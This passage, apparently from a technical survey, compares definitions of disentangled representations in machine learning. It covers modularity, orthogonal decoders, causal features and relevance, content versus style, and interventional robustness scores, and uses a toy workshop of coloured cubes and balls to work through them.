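But such a definition would exclude encoders that are good enough for one of these uses, such as the rotated encoder, which allows the transfer from red objects to blue ones.

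Some aims of disentanglement are incompatible. A classifier that must never use colour is safest with an encoder that discards it, whereas recolouring objects requires an encoder that keeps it. No definition can require both unless it first specifies which factors to keep, and that choice depends on what the representation is used for.

### Combinations that never occur

Most definitions work best when every combination of factor values can occur. Suppose that shape and colour are independent and all four combinations are equally common. The encoder that outputs s and c then passes every test in the table below. Now suppose that the workshop makes only red cubes and blue balls:

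| Criterion | Result for the encoder that outputs s and c |
|---|---|
| Independent codes | Fails, because the two codes are always equal |
| Modularity, defined by changing one factor at a time | Passes, but so does every other encoder, because nobody can change one factor alone |
| Almudévar and Ortega's conditional information | Passes, but so does an encoder that swaps the two codes |
| Symmetry | The only possible change is "swap both", so shape and colour count as one factor |
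| Mutual information gap | 0, because both codes are equally informative about each factor |

The definitions therefore agree on the easy case but differ when some combinations of factor values are missing. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* counts factors as separate only if every combination of their values is possible. Altitude and temperature correlate, for example, but a heated room on a mountain shows that they can vary separately. The paper acknowledges that a learner may be unable to tell the two apart if the data set contains no such room.

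Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, assume less. They require that each factor can vary a little in any direction from every point that occurs, so extreme values need not all occur together. To extend a result from small neighbourhoods to the whole range, they also need the range to be free of certain kinds of holes or breaks. On a ring-shaped running track, for example, a line of constant x can cross the track twice, and a code could follow one rule for x at the upper crossing and another at the lower one. Near any point it would look like a pure code for x, yet the same x could be encoded in two different ways.

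### Functions, symmetries and probabilities

Definitions can also differ in the mathematics they use to combine parts into a whole. In their earlier comparison of definitions, Zhang and Sugiyama found that functions, symmetries and probabilities follow different rules.

Functions are the simplest case. An encoder that outputs a shape code and a colour code is equivalent to two separate encoders, because if we know what each does with every photograph, we know everything about the pair. Modularity then requires only that the first code be a function of shape and the second a function of colour.

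Symmetries behave in much the same way, and Zhang and Sugiyama obtain the definition of Higgins and colleagues as a special case. But a definition can rule out an encoder with a constant output in two ways. It can require different transformations to have different effects on the codes, or different states to have different codes. Suppose the object in the grid world can be a cube or a ball and no transformation changes its shape. An encoder that ignores shape meets the first requirement, since every move still has its own effect on the codes, but fails the second, since states that differ only in shape get the same code.

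With probabilities, the distributions of the parts no longer determine the distribution of the whole. Half of the workshop's objects are cubes and half are red, but we can't work out the share of red cubes from those two facts alone. It is 41 per cent with the two printers, would be 25 per cent if shape and colour were independent, and could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent. Zhang and Sugiyama restate the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues in these terms.

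The same problem arises when the encoder is random. Suppose it produces two codes, each a copy of its own factor plus a random error. If the two errors are always equal, the codes still rise and fall together across repeated encodings of the same object. The probabilistic version of modularity therefore also requires the codes to be independent of each other once the factors are known. An encoder without randomness meets this condition automatically.

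Relations are looser than functions because they allow one combination of factors to have several photographs or none. Suppose every photograph of a red cube is either bright with the cube on the left or dark with the cube on the right. Separate lists of the possible lighting conditions and positions would omit the link between lighting and position.

A definition of disentanglement can change when someone translates it from one kind of mathematics to another, but the resulting differences are not a deep conflict. Zhang and Sugiyama conclude that the approaches share a common core, and they identify conditions that the different versions need.

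### Choosing by purpose, or keeping two properties

One response is to define disentanglement for a particular purpose. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) examines two correlated factors in ten models of molecules: composition (which elements are present and in what proportions) and geometry (how the atoms are arranged). The paper calls a representation linearly disentangled if a linear probe can still recover geometry after the researchers remove everything that composition predicts linearly.

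The same idea applies to shape and colour with the two printers. The best linear prediction of colour c from shape s is 0.64s, so removing what shape predicts leaves c − 0.64s. This is 0.36 or 1.64 for red objects and −0.36 or −1.64 for blue ones, so its sign still gives the colour. The rotated encoder also passes, because its codes are weighted sums of s and c. The test is therefore unsuitable for someone who needs separate codes, but it answers the researchers' question about information.

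*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* instead measures disentanglement against a known set of parameters. It draws a graph of which codes depend on which parameters, and calls the representation disentangled if the graph pairs them one to one. Each code can be a linear or nonlinear rescaling of its parameter. This definition is precise, but choosing different parameters could change the result.

Zhang and Sugiyama prefer a general definition with two core properties, modularity and explicitness. In *Enriching Disentanglement* they turn such properties into scores by measuring how far an encoder is from satisfying them. One of their examples has two factors that are each 0 or 1, and an encoder that is not modular. The last column below shows the closest modular encoder, measured by squared distance:

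| Factors | Codes | Closest modular codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 4 |
| 0, 1 | 3, 4 | 2, 6 |
| 1, 0 | 5, 6 | 6, 4 |
| 1, 1 | 7, 8 | 6, 6 |

In a modular encoder, the first code may depend only on the first factor, so the values 1 and 3 become their average, 2. The second code may depend only on the second factor, so 2 and 6 become 4. The original codes differ from the modular ones by 1 in the first position and 2 in the second, so the average squared distance is 1² + 2² = 5. A score of this type is zero exactly when the encoder is modular, so it measures modularity separately from compactness and other properties.

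This approach settles which properties to require, at least for people who accept the two. It still needs a list of factors, and it assumes that every combination of their values is possible.

### Defining factors by the decoder

A more ambitious response is to define factors by their effects on the observation. If we change one code slightly and decode the result, each pixel changes by some amount. Together these amounts form a direction in the space of all possible images. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* and Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, use the condition that different codes have perpendicular directions. For any two codes zᵢ and zⱼ, multiplying their effects on each pixel and adding up the products must give zero:

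Σₚ (∂xₚ/∂zᵢ) × (∂xₚ/∂zⱼ) = 0

where xₚ is the value of pixel p. The researchers call this orthogonality.

Requiring each code to move the image in a direction perpendicular to the others can detect rotations that statistical independence misses. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and standard normal. Increasing z₁ by one unit moves the image by (2, 0), and increasing z₂ by one unit moves it by (0, 1). If we rotate the codes by 45 degrees, their distribution stays the same, but they now move the image by (1.41, −0.71) and (1.41, 0.71). These directions are not perpendicular, because their dot product is 1.5, not 0. If both original codes had moved the image equally far, the rotated directions would still be perpendicular, and the condition would not detect the rotation.

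Galperin and Köthe add a penalty for departures from orthogonality to a normalizing flow, a reversible network with as many codes as the image has pixel values. The penalty compares the lengths of the directions with the volume they span:

penalty = Σᵢ log(length of direction i) − log(volume)

The original directions in the example have lengths 2 and 1 and span an area of 2, so the penalty is log 2 − log 2 = 0. The rotated directions both have length 1.58 and span the same area, so the penalty is log 2.5 − log 2 = 0.22. Galperin and Köthe call the resulting models entropy-ordered flows because the codes are ranked after training by how much the data vary along each one. They keep the penalty soft because they suspect that perfectly orthogonal decoders with independent codes cannot represent every distribution.

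The aim is to find codes that reappear when training is repeated from a different starting point, not to recover the true factors of photographs, which nobody knows. On small photographs of celebrities, about 121 of 2,352 codes reappeared after 300 passes through the data, and about 154 after 500. At most 16 of 32 codes reappeared in VAEs, and none did in the same flow trained without the penalty.

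But stable codes need not be meaningful. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, reproduced about 650 components in the same test, as its design guarantees. On artificial images with known factors, the most stable flow had the best DCI score in the comparison on Shapes3D, 0.52, but scored only 0.07 on dSprites, where β-TCVAE reached 0.25.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* makes the stronger claim that orthogonality is part of what defines a factor, rather than a property to verify in the data. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) says that the original analysis of orthogonal decoders lacked a global identifiability result, and *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) says that the question is not fully understood. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* proves that factors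 can be identified from the data even when they are correlated, up to their order and the scale of each, under two further assumptions. The factors must have bounded ranges in which all combinations can occur, and changing several factors together must not reveal structure that is invisible when they change one at a time.

The paper tested the theorem on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, generated to satisfy its assumptions. Flows with the orthogonality penalty often recovered the factors almost perfectly, while those without it consistently failed. In another experiment, removing a β-VAE's built-in preference for perpendicular directions lowered its average DCI score on Shapes3D from 0.53 to 0.18. This is good evidence that orthogonality helps on such images, but it does not show that everything people regard as a factor has a perpendicular effect.

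### What decoder geometry still assumes

The ball on the field shows why orthogonality needs a second assumption. Suppose the observation is the ball's position on a map. Increasing r moves the ball directly away from the fixed point, and increasing θ moves it at right angles to that direction. So (r, θ) and (x, y) are both orthogonal. Requiring that all combinations of values be possible then favours (x, y) on a rectangular field and (r, θ) on the baseball outfield. The choice of factors again depends on which positions occur, but no longer on how often they occur.

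Whether two factors have perpendicular effects also depends on how we measure distance between observations. If we stretch the map to twice its width, x and y still have perpendicular effects, but r and θ no longer do. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) raises the same concern about a related geometric method, but argues that most data come with units of measurement that make it easier to choose a distance. That is plausible for positions in metres, but it is less obvious that differences between pixel values are the right way to measure changes in shape or age.

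Some ordinary factors fail the test. For example, the size and brightness of a bright ball on a dark background are not separate factors under this definition, even if a graphics program sets them independently. Brightening the ball raises the values of all its pixels, and enlarging it raises the values at its edge. Both effects are positive where they overlap, so the sum of their products cannot be zero. Brightness and horizontal position pass, because moving the ball slightly to the right brightens one edge and darkens the other, so the products cancel.

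Orthogonality is also only one way of separating effects, so even researchers who define disentanglement through the decoder disagree about the definition. Matthes and colleagues say there is no universal notion of independent mechanisms, and they analyse several. The strictest requires each factor to affect different pixels, which suits separate objects but not the colour and brightness of the same object. A looser one lets the affected areas overlap as long as neither contains the other, which allows for shadows and reflections.

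A perpendicular decoder also does not guarantee independence. Galperin and Köthe give the example x₁ = (z₁² − z₂²)/2, x₂ = z₁z₂, where the effects of the codes are perpendicular but the resulting density does not split into a separate function of each code. With x₁ = e^(z₁ + z₂), x₂ = e^(z₂ − z₁), the density splits but the effects are not perpendicular. Polar coordinates have both properties.

*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) avoids orthogonality by assuming that the decoder consists of linear pieces and that the codes follow a mixture of bell curves. Under further conditions, the data then identify the decoder, but only up to a linear map and a shift of all the codes. That map can still mix shape with colour, and ruling this out requires an assumption about independence within each bell curve.

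### How much the disagreement matters

Much of the variety in definitions is harmless. A chemist who wants to recover geometry and an artist who wants to recolour a cube have no reason to share a definition, and sharing one could make either job harder.

The lack of a single definition becomes harmful when people use evidence for one property to support a claim about another. Zhang and Sugiyama point out that researchers often introduce a new method together with a new score, without proving that the method optimises the score. A reader may also take "disentangled" to mean that a network has found the true factors, when the experiment showed only that its codes reappear across training runs. Researchers could prevent most of these mistakes by stating which factors they mean and which property they tested.

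Every proposal for finding the factors of a street photograph without labels relies on an assumption about the world, such as that the factors are independent or that their effects are perpendicular. Different assumptions can lead to different factors from the same photographs, and better labelling would not tell us what the factors are. With such photographs, researchers disagree about which assumption is true or useful, and they cannot resolve that by agreeing on a definition.

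## Separate in meaning or relevant as a cause

Even when everyone agrees on the factors and an encoder gives each one its own code, a program that predicts a target from the codes still has to select the relevant ones. Perfect separation doesn't determine which those are, because it depends on how the codes relate to the factors, while a code's relevance depends on how its factor relates to the target.

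### What makes an object roll

Suppose the owner of the workshop with two printers wants to predict whether an object will roll when someone pushes it. Balls roll and cubes don't, whatever their colour, so the target depends on shape alone:

printer → shape → rolling

printer → colour

Colour is still a good predictor. Balls make up 82 per cent of the blue objects and 18 per cent of the red ones, so the rule "blue objects roll and red ones don't" is right 82 per cent of the time. If the owner starts choosing each object's colour by tossing a coin, only half of the blue objects will be balls, and the rule will be right 50 per cent of the time. The rule "balls roll and cubes don't" is always right either way.

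An encoder that outputs shape s and colour c separates the two factors perfectly, but the codes alone don't indicate that s is the one that determines whether an object rolls. Someone with examples labelled by whether the object rolls can learn this, because the examples include both red balls and blue cubes, and red balls roll just as blue ones do. Separate codes make this comparison easy, but it still requires the labels.

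Learners tend to go wrong when the relevant factor is hard to see. Suppose the photographs are so blurred that a program reads the shape correctly only 75 per cent of the time, whatever the colour. In the original workshop, colour is then the better guide, and the most accurate strategy is to follow it whenever the two disagree. This strategy is 82 per cent accurate there but only 50 per cent accurate once the colours are random, while using the blurred shape would still be 75 per cent accurate.

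### The visual cause and the spurious correlate

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, divide the information that an image contains about a target into a causal part and a spurious part. Their target T is the behaviour of a person, animal or machine that responds to the image. Hidden variables produce the image I, and some of them may also affect T directly. The researchers group images in two ways:

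- Two images i and j are in the same observational class if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j), so that seeing either one leads to the same prediction.
- They are in the same causal class if P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)), where man(I = i) means changing the pixels to image i while leaving the hidden variables as they are.

The visual cause C is a variable that records which causal class an image is in. The spurious correlate S distinguishes the observational classes within each causal class.

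In their main example, two coin tosses determine what an image contains. If the first coin lands heads, the image has a vertical bar, and if the second lands heads, it has a horizontal bar. The target behaviour becomes more likely if there is a horizontal bar, and also if the first coin landed heads. The numbers below are invented to show how this works:

| Image | P(T) on seeing the image | P(T) after editing a picture into this image |
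|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Both bars | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Drawing a vertical bar on the picture does not change how the first coin landed, so the last column averages over heads and tails. There are four observational classes but only two causal ones. C records whether the picture has a horizontal bar, and S whether it has a vertical one.

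Chalupka and colleagues prove that C and S together contain all the information in the image about T, and that no variable with lower entropy does. They also prove that causal classes are almost always unions of observational classes. An experimenter therefore needs to test only one image from each observational class, or four in this example, however many images there are. The exceptions require an exact coincidence. If the first column were 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the two images with a single bar would share an observational class, but editing a picture into one would give a probability of 0.3, and into the other 0.7.

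In the workshop, editing a photograph of a cube to show a ball doesn't make the cube roll, so no feature of the photograph is a visual cause of rolling. Chalupka and colleagues make the same point about a barometer, whose needle doesn't cause the weather but may cause someone who sees it to pack an umbrella. The target has to be something like an annotator's judgment, from the photograph, of whether the object would roll, and shape is the visual cause of that judgment.

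Colour correlates with the answer, but it is not part of the spurious correlate S. Once we know the shape, knowing the colour as well does not help us predict what the annotator will write, so S has only one value. Colour would become part of S if the annotator also knew which printer had made the object and let that influence the answer. So S covers only spurious information that would improve a prediction already based on the cause.

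### Sufficient and necessary features

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, use two measures from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to judge whether a feature is relevant. They assume that annotators label the images from the images alone. Let Z be a feature of an image and Y the image's label. Y(Z = z) is the label the image would have received if someone had set Z to z and changed nothing else.

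The probability of sufficiency is

PS = P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y)

This concerns images that have neither the feature nor the label, and gives the probability that adding the feature would produce the label. The probability of necessity is

PN = P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y | Z = z, Y = y)

Wang and Jordan call a representation non-spurious if it has a high probability of sufficiency, and efficient if it has a high probability of necessity. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding a feature to an image that has neither the feature nor the label would produce the label. For example, adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog makes people label it "dog", whereas adding grass does not, however often dogs and grass appear together. The probability of necessity is the probability that removing the feature from an image that has both would remove the label.

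The cubes are the only objects in the workshop that are not balls and do not roll. Turning any of them into a ball would make the annotator write "rolls", so the feature "ball" has a probability of sufficiency of 1. The red cubes are the only objects that are not blue and do not roll. Painting them blue would not change what the annotator writes, so the feature "blue" has a probability of sufficiency of 0.

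A third feature, "blue ball", shows why necessity matters too. It is sufficient, because turning any cube into a blue ball would change the answer to "rolls". But it is not fully necessary, because a blue ball can lose the feature by becoming a red ball, which also rolls. If we replace a blue ball with one of the other three kinds of object, chosen in proportion to their frequency, the replacement is a cube with probability 0.50/0.59 = 0.85.

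| Feature used to predict rolling | Accuracy with two printers | Accuracy with random colours | PS | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 82% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Blue ball | 91% | 75% | 1 | 0.85 |

(PS and PN are for the workshop with two printers.)

When a representation has several codes, Wang and Jordan judge each one while holding the others fixed. Suppose the first code determines the label and the second is a slightly noisy copy of it. The pair scores well, but the second code scores poorly because it adds nothing once the first is known.

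### Estimating relevance from ordinary data

Nobody can observe the same photograph both with and without a feature, so these probabilities are hard to measure directly. Wang and Jordan therefore work with a lower limit on PNS, the probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient:

PNS ≥ P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z))

Ordinary data can be enough to estimate the right-hand side if one adjusts for whatever makes the features vary together, which in the workshop is the printer. Among the objects from printer A, 10 per cent of the blue ones and 10 per cent of the red ones roll. For printer B, both figures are 90 per cent. Averaging over the printers gives

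P(rolls | do(blue)) = ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.5

and the same for red, so the lower limit for "blue" is 0. Without the adjustment, the difference would be 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. For "ball" the lower limit is 1.

Their method, CAUSAL-REP, applies this idea to images in three steps:

1. Fit a model such as a VAE to the images, and use it to estimate the hidden common cause that makes the pixels of each image vary together.
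2. Search for codes with high lower limits on PNS, adjusting for the common cause. Penalties discourage codes that the common cause predicts too well and codes that depend on many pixels.
3. Train an ordinary predictor on these codes alone.

The first step works only if the common cause can be identified from the image. In the workshop, a photograph showing only shape and colour would not be enough. A red cube almost certainly came from printer A (0.405/0.41, or about 99 per cent), but a blue cube is equally likely to have come from either printer. The photographs would have to show another feature, such as a surface texture that differs between the printers. Wang and Jordan argue that the condition is often approximately true when a few hidden variables drive a large number of pixels.

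They tested CAUSAL-REP on the 3s and 8s in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours. In the training set, each 3 was red with probability p and otherwise green, while each 8 was green with probability p and otherwise red. They also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognised every digit could match only 75 per cent of the labels. In the test set they reversed the colours, making each 3 red with probability 1 − p and each 8 red with probability p.

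With p = 0.9, a predictor that used only colour would be right 70 per cent of the time in training (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), but only 30 per cent in the test (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25). Wang and Jordan report that CAUSAL-REP stayed close to the 75 per cent ceiling at every strength of spurious correlation they tried. Above a correlation of 0.5, it beat both an ordinary neural network and a predictor based on VAE codes, whose accuracy fell quickly as the correlation grew.

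This test is fairly easy, because colour adds no information once the digit is known, and the best predictor doesn't use it even on the training data. Wang and Jordan ran a harder test on product, hotel and restaurant reviews. They randomly added the words "as", "also", "am" and "an" to positive reviews in the training set, so these words helped predict the rating there. A standard logistic regression ranked the added words among the most informative. CAUSAL-REP selected other words, and its accuracy hardly changed when the added words were absent.

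The results on photographs of celebrities are much weaker. For five pairs of attributes, such as arched eyebrows and bags under the eyes, CAUSAL-REP beat the ordinary network by only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points when the correlation was reversed, and its accuracy was between 52 and 60 per cent. Ignoring spurious features can also reduce accuracy while conditions stay the same. On ordinary test data from reviews of Kindle books, logistic regression was 85.0 per cent accurate and CAUSAL-REP 61.8 per cent. On a test set designed to penalise spurious cues, logistic regression was 46.8 per cent accurate and CAUSAL-REP 57.2 per cent.

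### When two features always occur together

If a relevant feature and a spurious one are perfectly correlated in the training data, CAUSAL-REP selects neither. Suppose printer A makes only red cubes and printer B only blue balls. To measure the effect of colour, the method would have to compare red and blue objects from the same printer, but each printer uses only one colour. It can't measure the effect of shape either, since each printer makes only one shape.

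Wang and Jordan give a general argument about features that depend on different pixels. Their model assumes that the pixels are independent given the common cause, so the two features must be too. But two features that are always equal can be independent given the common cause only if it fixes both. Neither feature can then change while the common cause stays the same, so the lower limit on PNS cannot be estimated. CAUSAL-REP is restricted to features for which this limit can be estimated.

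Selecting neither feature is reasonable, because the data contain no evidence about which one matters. An ordinary classifier would use one or both without warning, and might be right. An encoder with separate codes for shape and colour would not help, since the two codes would predict equally well.

### Content and style

Another approach divides the factors by relevance before learning begins. Researchers call the factors that matter for a task "content" and the others "style". *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) formally defines a representation as separating content from style if some of its codes stay the same whenever an intervention changes the style but not the content.

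This is weaker than giving every factor its own code. The other codes may depend on content as well as style, and the content codes may mix different content factors. If the task is to predict rolling, shape is the content and colour is the style. The encoder that outputs s and s × c then passes, because s ignores colour, even though the second code mixes colour with shape. If the task is to predict colour, the same encoder fails in any useful sense, because both codes change with shape. (As with modularity, the content codes must also be informative, or a constant code would pass.)

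Marconato and colleagues assume that changing the content does not change the style, and vice versa, although a common cause may make them correlate. That assumption fails if some factors affect others. Someone also has to specify which factors belong to the content, and the images alone don't determine this.

In computer vision, the division between content and style often reflects the kind of task. *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* (Liu, Thermos et al., 2021) studies models that store content as a map of the image and style as a list of numbers. The map is meant to hold what is needed to outline an object or locate its parts, while the list holds colour and texture. The separation comes partly from design choices, such as restricting the map to binary values or using normalisation to remove style information from it.

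The researchers weakened or removed such constraints in three models, used for image translation, segmentation and pose estimation. They found that somewhat less separation could improve performance, while forcing more could hurt both performance and the interpretability of the content. Their results give no reason to maximise separation for its own sake, even when the division into content and style suits the task.

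### Correlations hidden inside a label

A method can also lose relevant information by removing a correlation too crudely. Suppose the workshop starts to print cylinders, which also roll. Half of the rolling objects are now balls and half are cylinders, and 75 per cent of the balls but only 25 per cent of the cylinders are blue. Half of the rolling objects are therefore blue, but colour still correlates with shape among them. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, call this a hidden correlation, because the label "rolls" does not distinguish balls from cylinders.

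Some methods require the code for rolling to be independent of the code for colour among objects with the same label. If the first code distinguishes balls from cylinders and the second records colour, the two will be correlated. The encoder can then meet the requirement only by losing information about kind or colour. Losing the kind may make rolling harder to predict, since a cylinder seen from the side has straight edges like a cube, and a program may need to recognise cylinders separately. Requiring independence separately among balls and among cylinders avoids this problem.

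The kinds usually have no labels, so Hu and Chen look for them by clustering the codes. A cluster that mixes balls with cylinders causes the same loss of information, which makes the next round of clustering worse. To prevent this, their method learns weights that relax the independence requirement where it would destroy useful information. The pattern of weights also determines which clusters are split.

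One of their tests uses a different version of Colored MNIST, in which the target is whether a digit is even or odd. The kinds are the individual digits, and colour correlates with both the target and the digit. After training, Hu and Chen reversed the correlations and measured accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hu and Chen's method | 85.2% |
| Best competing method | 81.7% |
| Ordinary supervised training | 79.2% |
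| Independence required within each label only | 58.5% |

In the last row, the wrong independence requirement made the method perform far worse than ordinary training, which did not try to separate the codes. Across seven data sets, including recordings of human movement and machine faults, Hu and Chen's method beat the best competitor by an average of 7.8 percentage points. But it needs labels for both the target and the other attribute, so someone has already decided what counts as relevant.

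### Relevance depends on the target

A critic could object that relevance is not a property of a representation. Suppose the owner of the workshop now wants to predict whether an object will stand out against a red wall, instead of whether it will roll. Colour is then the cause, and shape is the spurious feature. The probability of sufficiency for "blue" rises from 0 to 1, although the encoder, its codes and the photographs have not changed.

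A claim that a code is "causally relevant" is incomplete unless it names a target, and the formal definitions reflect this. Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause relative to a target behaviour, Wang and Jordan define sufficiency relative to a label, and the line between content and style depends on the task.

A claim can depend on a target without being arbitrary. Once we have chosen rolling as the target, we can test whether colour matters by painting cubes blue and pushing them, and our interests don't affect the result. Disentanglement similarly depends on the choice of factors, but once we have chosen them, whether a representation is disentangled is a matter of fact.

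Separate codes are most useful when the target may change or is not yet known. With s and c, a program that predicts rolling can use s alone, and one that predicts visibility against the wall can use c alone. With s and s × c, the program that predicts rolling can still use s alone, but the one that predicts visibility needs both codes.

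## Causal definitions of disentanglement, and whether they are narrower

Modularity can be defined for any list of factors, even one in which some factors cause others. Two causal definitions each add a requirement. Suter and colleagues require that the factors not affect one another. Researchers in causal representation learning allow factors to affect one another, but want the representation to come with a correct account of which factors cause which.

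### Factors that do not affect one another

Suter and colleagues begin with the process that produces the data, not with the encoder. They call it a disentangled causal process if it has a structural causal model of this form:

C := N_C

Gᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Nᵢ) for each factor i

X := g(G₁, …, G_K, N_X)

C stands for one or more confounders, G₁ to G_K for the factors, X for the observation and each N for noise. The noise terms are all independent. A factor's direct causes, PAᵢ, can include only confounders, so no factor appears in another factor's equation, though several factors may depend on the same confounder.

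The workshop with two printers fits this form, with the printer as the confounder. Seeing a cube and making one have different consequences for colour, because the two printers get different weights:

P(red | cube) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(red | do(cube)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Someone who sees a cube can infer that it probably came from printer A, so A gets a weight of 0.9. But forcing the next object to be a cube provides no information about the printer, so A keeps its weight of 0.5. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives the general formula for such calculations.

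These equations restrict the factors but not the encoder. Marconato and colleagues therefore distinguish disentangled variables, each of which can be changed without affecting the others, from disentangled representations. They call a representation disentangled if every code has a factor that, when held fixed, prevents interventions on the other factors from changing the code. Wang and Jordan combine both requirements in one definition, in which the codes represent features that generate the data and do not affect each other.

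### The interventional robustness score

Suter and colleagues measure how well a factor shields a code. Let Z be the code, and set the factor Gᵢ to a value g. The post-interventional disagreement is the change in the code's average when someone also sets the other factors to particular values h:

disagreement = | E[Z | do(Gᵢ = g)] − E[Z | do(Gᵢ = g, others = h)] |

They take the largest disagreement over all choices of h and average it over the values g, weighted by how often each occurs. The interventional robustness score (IRS) compares this with the furthest that any setting of the factors can move the code from its overall mean:

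IRS = 1 − (average worst disagreement) / (largest deviation from the mean)

A code's disentanglement score is its IRS for the factor that shields it best.

In the workshop, the code s scores 1, because nothing can change it while the shape stays fixed. The rotated code (s + c)/√2 scores lower. If someone makes every object a cube, half of them are still red and the code averages 0.71. Setting the colour as well changes the code to 1.41 or 0, and either value differs from that average by 0.71. The code's overall mean is 0 and its largest deviation from that mean is 1.41, so its score is 1 − 0.71/1.41 = 0.5.

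For the code s × c, fixing the shape gives an average of 0, and also choosing the colour gives 1 or −1, so the disagreement is 1. With the two printers, the code's mean is 0.64, its largest deviation is 1.64, and its score is 0.39. If shape and colour were independent, the mean would be 0 and the same code would score 0. Lower scores therefore depend partly on how common each combination is, although a score of 1 has the same meaning whatever the frequencies.

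**Estimating the score without intervening.** Suter and colleagues show that labelled photographs can replace the interventions. Suppose we want the average of the code s if someone painted every object red. The average over objects that are already red is 0.64, which wrongly suggests that paint affects the shape code. The correct calculation, called adjustment, takes the average for red cubes and the average for red balls, and weights them by the overall shares of cubes and balls:

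E[s | do(red)] = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

Reweighting individual photographs gives the same result. Of 1,000 photographs, about 410 show red cubes and 90 show red balls. Giving each red cube a weight of 1/0.82 = 1.22 and each red ball a weight of 1/0.18 = 5.56 makes each group count as 500 photographs.

This works without any record of the printers, because a printer influences the photograph only through shape and colour. It needs labels for all the factors and photographs of every relevant combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors, so evaluators may have to sort values into coarse bins. The formula also assumes that the factors do not affect one another. If a lamp's position determined the length of a shadow, weighting the shadow lengths by their usual frequencies would pair lamp positions with lengths they cannot produce.

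**Results.** Suter and colleagues trained five kinds of VAE, each with ten codes, on images that varied in shape, size, orientation and two coordinates of position. The other two columns are the scores of Eastwood and Williams:

| Model | IRS | DCI disentanglement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| β-VAE with a gradually changing penalty | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
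| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

β-TCVAE came first on IRS and last on both of the others. The researchers used published settings without further tuning, and the β-TCVAE settings came from work that had not counted shape as a factor, so the table is not a fair contest between methods. The scores also differ in how they average over codes that the network barely uses.

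Comparing the scores of single codes is more informative. One DIP-VAE code ranked in the top 18 per cent of all 50 codes by DCI and in the top third by mutual information, but in the bottom 4 per cent by IRS. On average it changed almost linearly with the object's size, but moving or turning the object could change it considerably even when the size stayed the same. DCI and mutual information compare a code with one factor at a time and can miss rare or combined effects, whereas IRS measures the worst case. Suter and colleagues recommend using both kinds of score.

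### Reddy's measures and complete confounding

Reddy, Godfrey and Balasubramanian (2021), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, adopt the same definition of a disentangled process but object that IRS ignores the decoder, so a network can score well on it and still produce poor images. They propose two more measures.

Unconfoundedness measures how far different factors use different codes. The evaluator uses IRS to choose a fixed number of codes for each factor. For each pair of factors, the evaluator then divides the number of shared codes by the number of codes that either factor uses. Unconfoundedness is one minus the average of these fractions. If the only two factors have codes 1, 2 and 3 and codes 2, 3 and 6, they share two codes out of four, so unconfoundedness is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

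Counterfactual generativeness tests the decoder. The evaluator changes the codes assigned to one factor, decodes the result, and records how much a separate image classifier's confidence in that factor's original value changes. The evaluator then does the same with all the other codes. The measure is the average difference between the two effects, and it is 1 if only a factor's own codes matter. In a picture of a ball, for instance, the background should change when its own codes are changed but not when the ball's are.

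To test these measures, Reddy and colleagues built CANDLE, a set of 12,546 images of computer-generated objects in front of photographed scenes. It has six factors: the object, its size, colour and angle, the scene, and the direction of an added light. Some combinations never occur, such as yellow objects on the bridge, which were left out because they would be hard to see. With five codes per factor, four unsupervised VAEs scored only 0.11 to 0.13 on unconfoundedness and 0.21 to 0.26 on counterfactual generativeness, while three of them had an IRS above 0.8. Adding labels for a tenth of the images and boxes marking where the objects were raised one model's scores to 0.27 and 0.28, respectively. Confounding is probably not the only reason for the low scores, since the networks often reproduced the background but left out the object.

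A simpler experiment isolated the confounding by using 432 images in which every cylinder was red, every cone green and every cube blue. All four VAEs scored 0.99 on IRS, 0 on unconfoundedness and at most 0.04 on counterfactual generativeness. Varying a single code of the β-VAE changed shape and colour together. The β-VAE's IRS was already 0.99 after ten passes through the data, when it still reconstructed the images badly.

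The IRS is high because of how it is estimated. The procedure tests whether colour affects a code while the shape stays fixed by comparing cubes of different colours. But all the cubes are blue, so the measured disagreement is zero, whatever the encoder does. Adjustment cannot fix this, because there are no red cubes to weight more heavily.

The unconfoundedness score of 0 is correct for these networks, but it too follows from the data. Grouping the images by shape gives the same groups as grouping them by colour, so IRS assigns the same codes to both factors. An encoder trained on other data, with separate codes for shape and colour, would also score 0 on these images. When confounding is complete, neither measure can distinguish a good encoder from a bad one.

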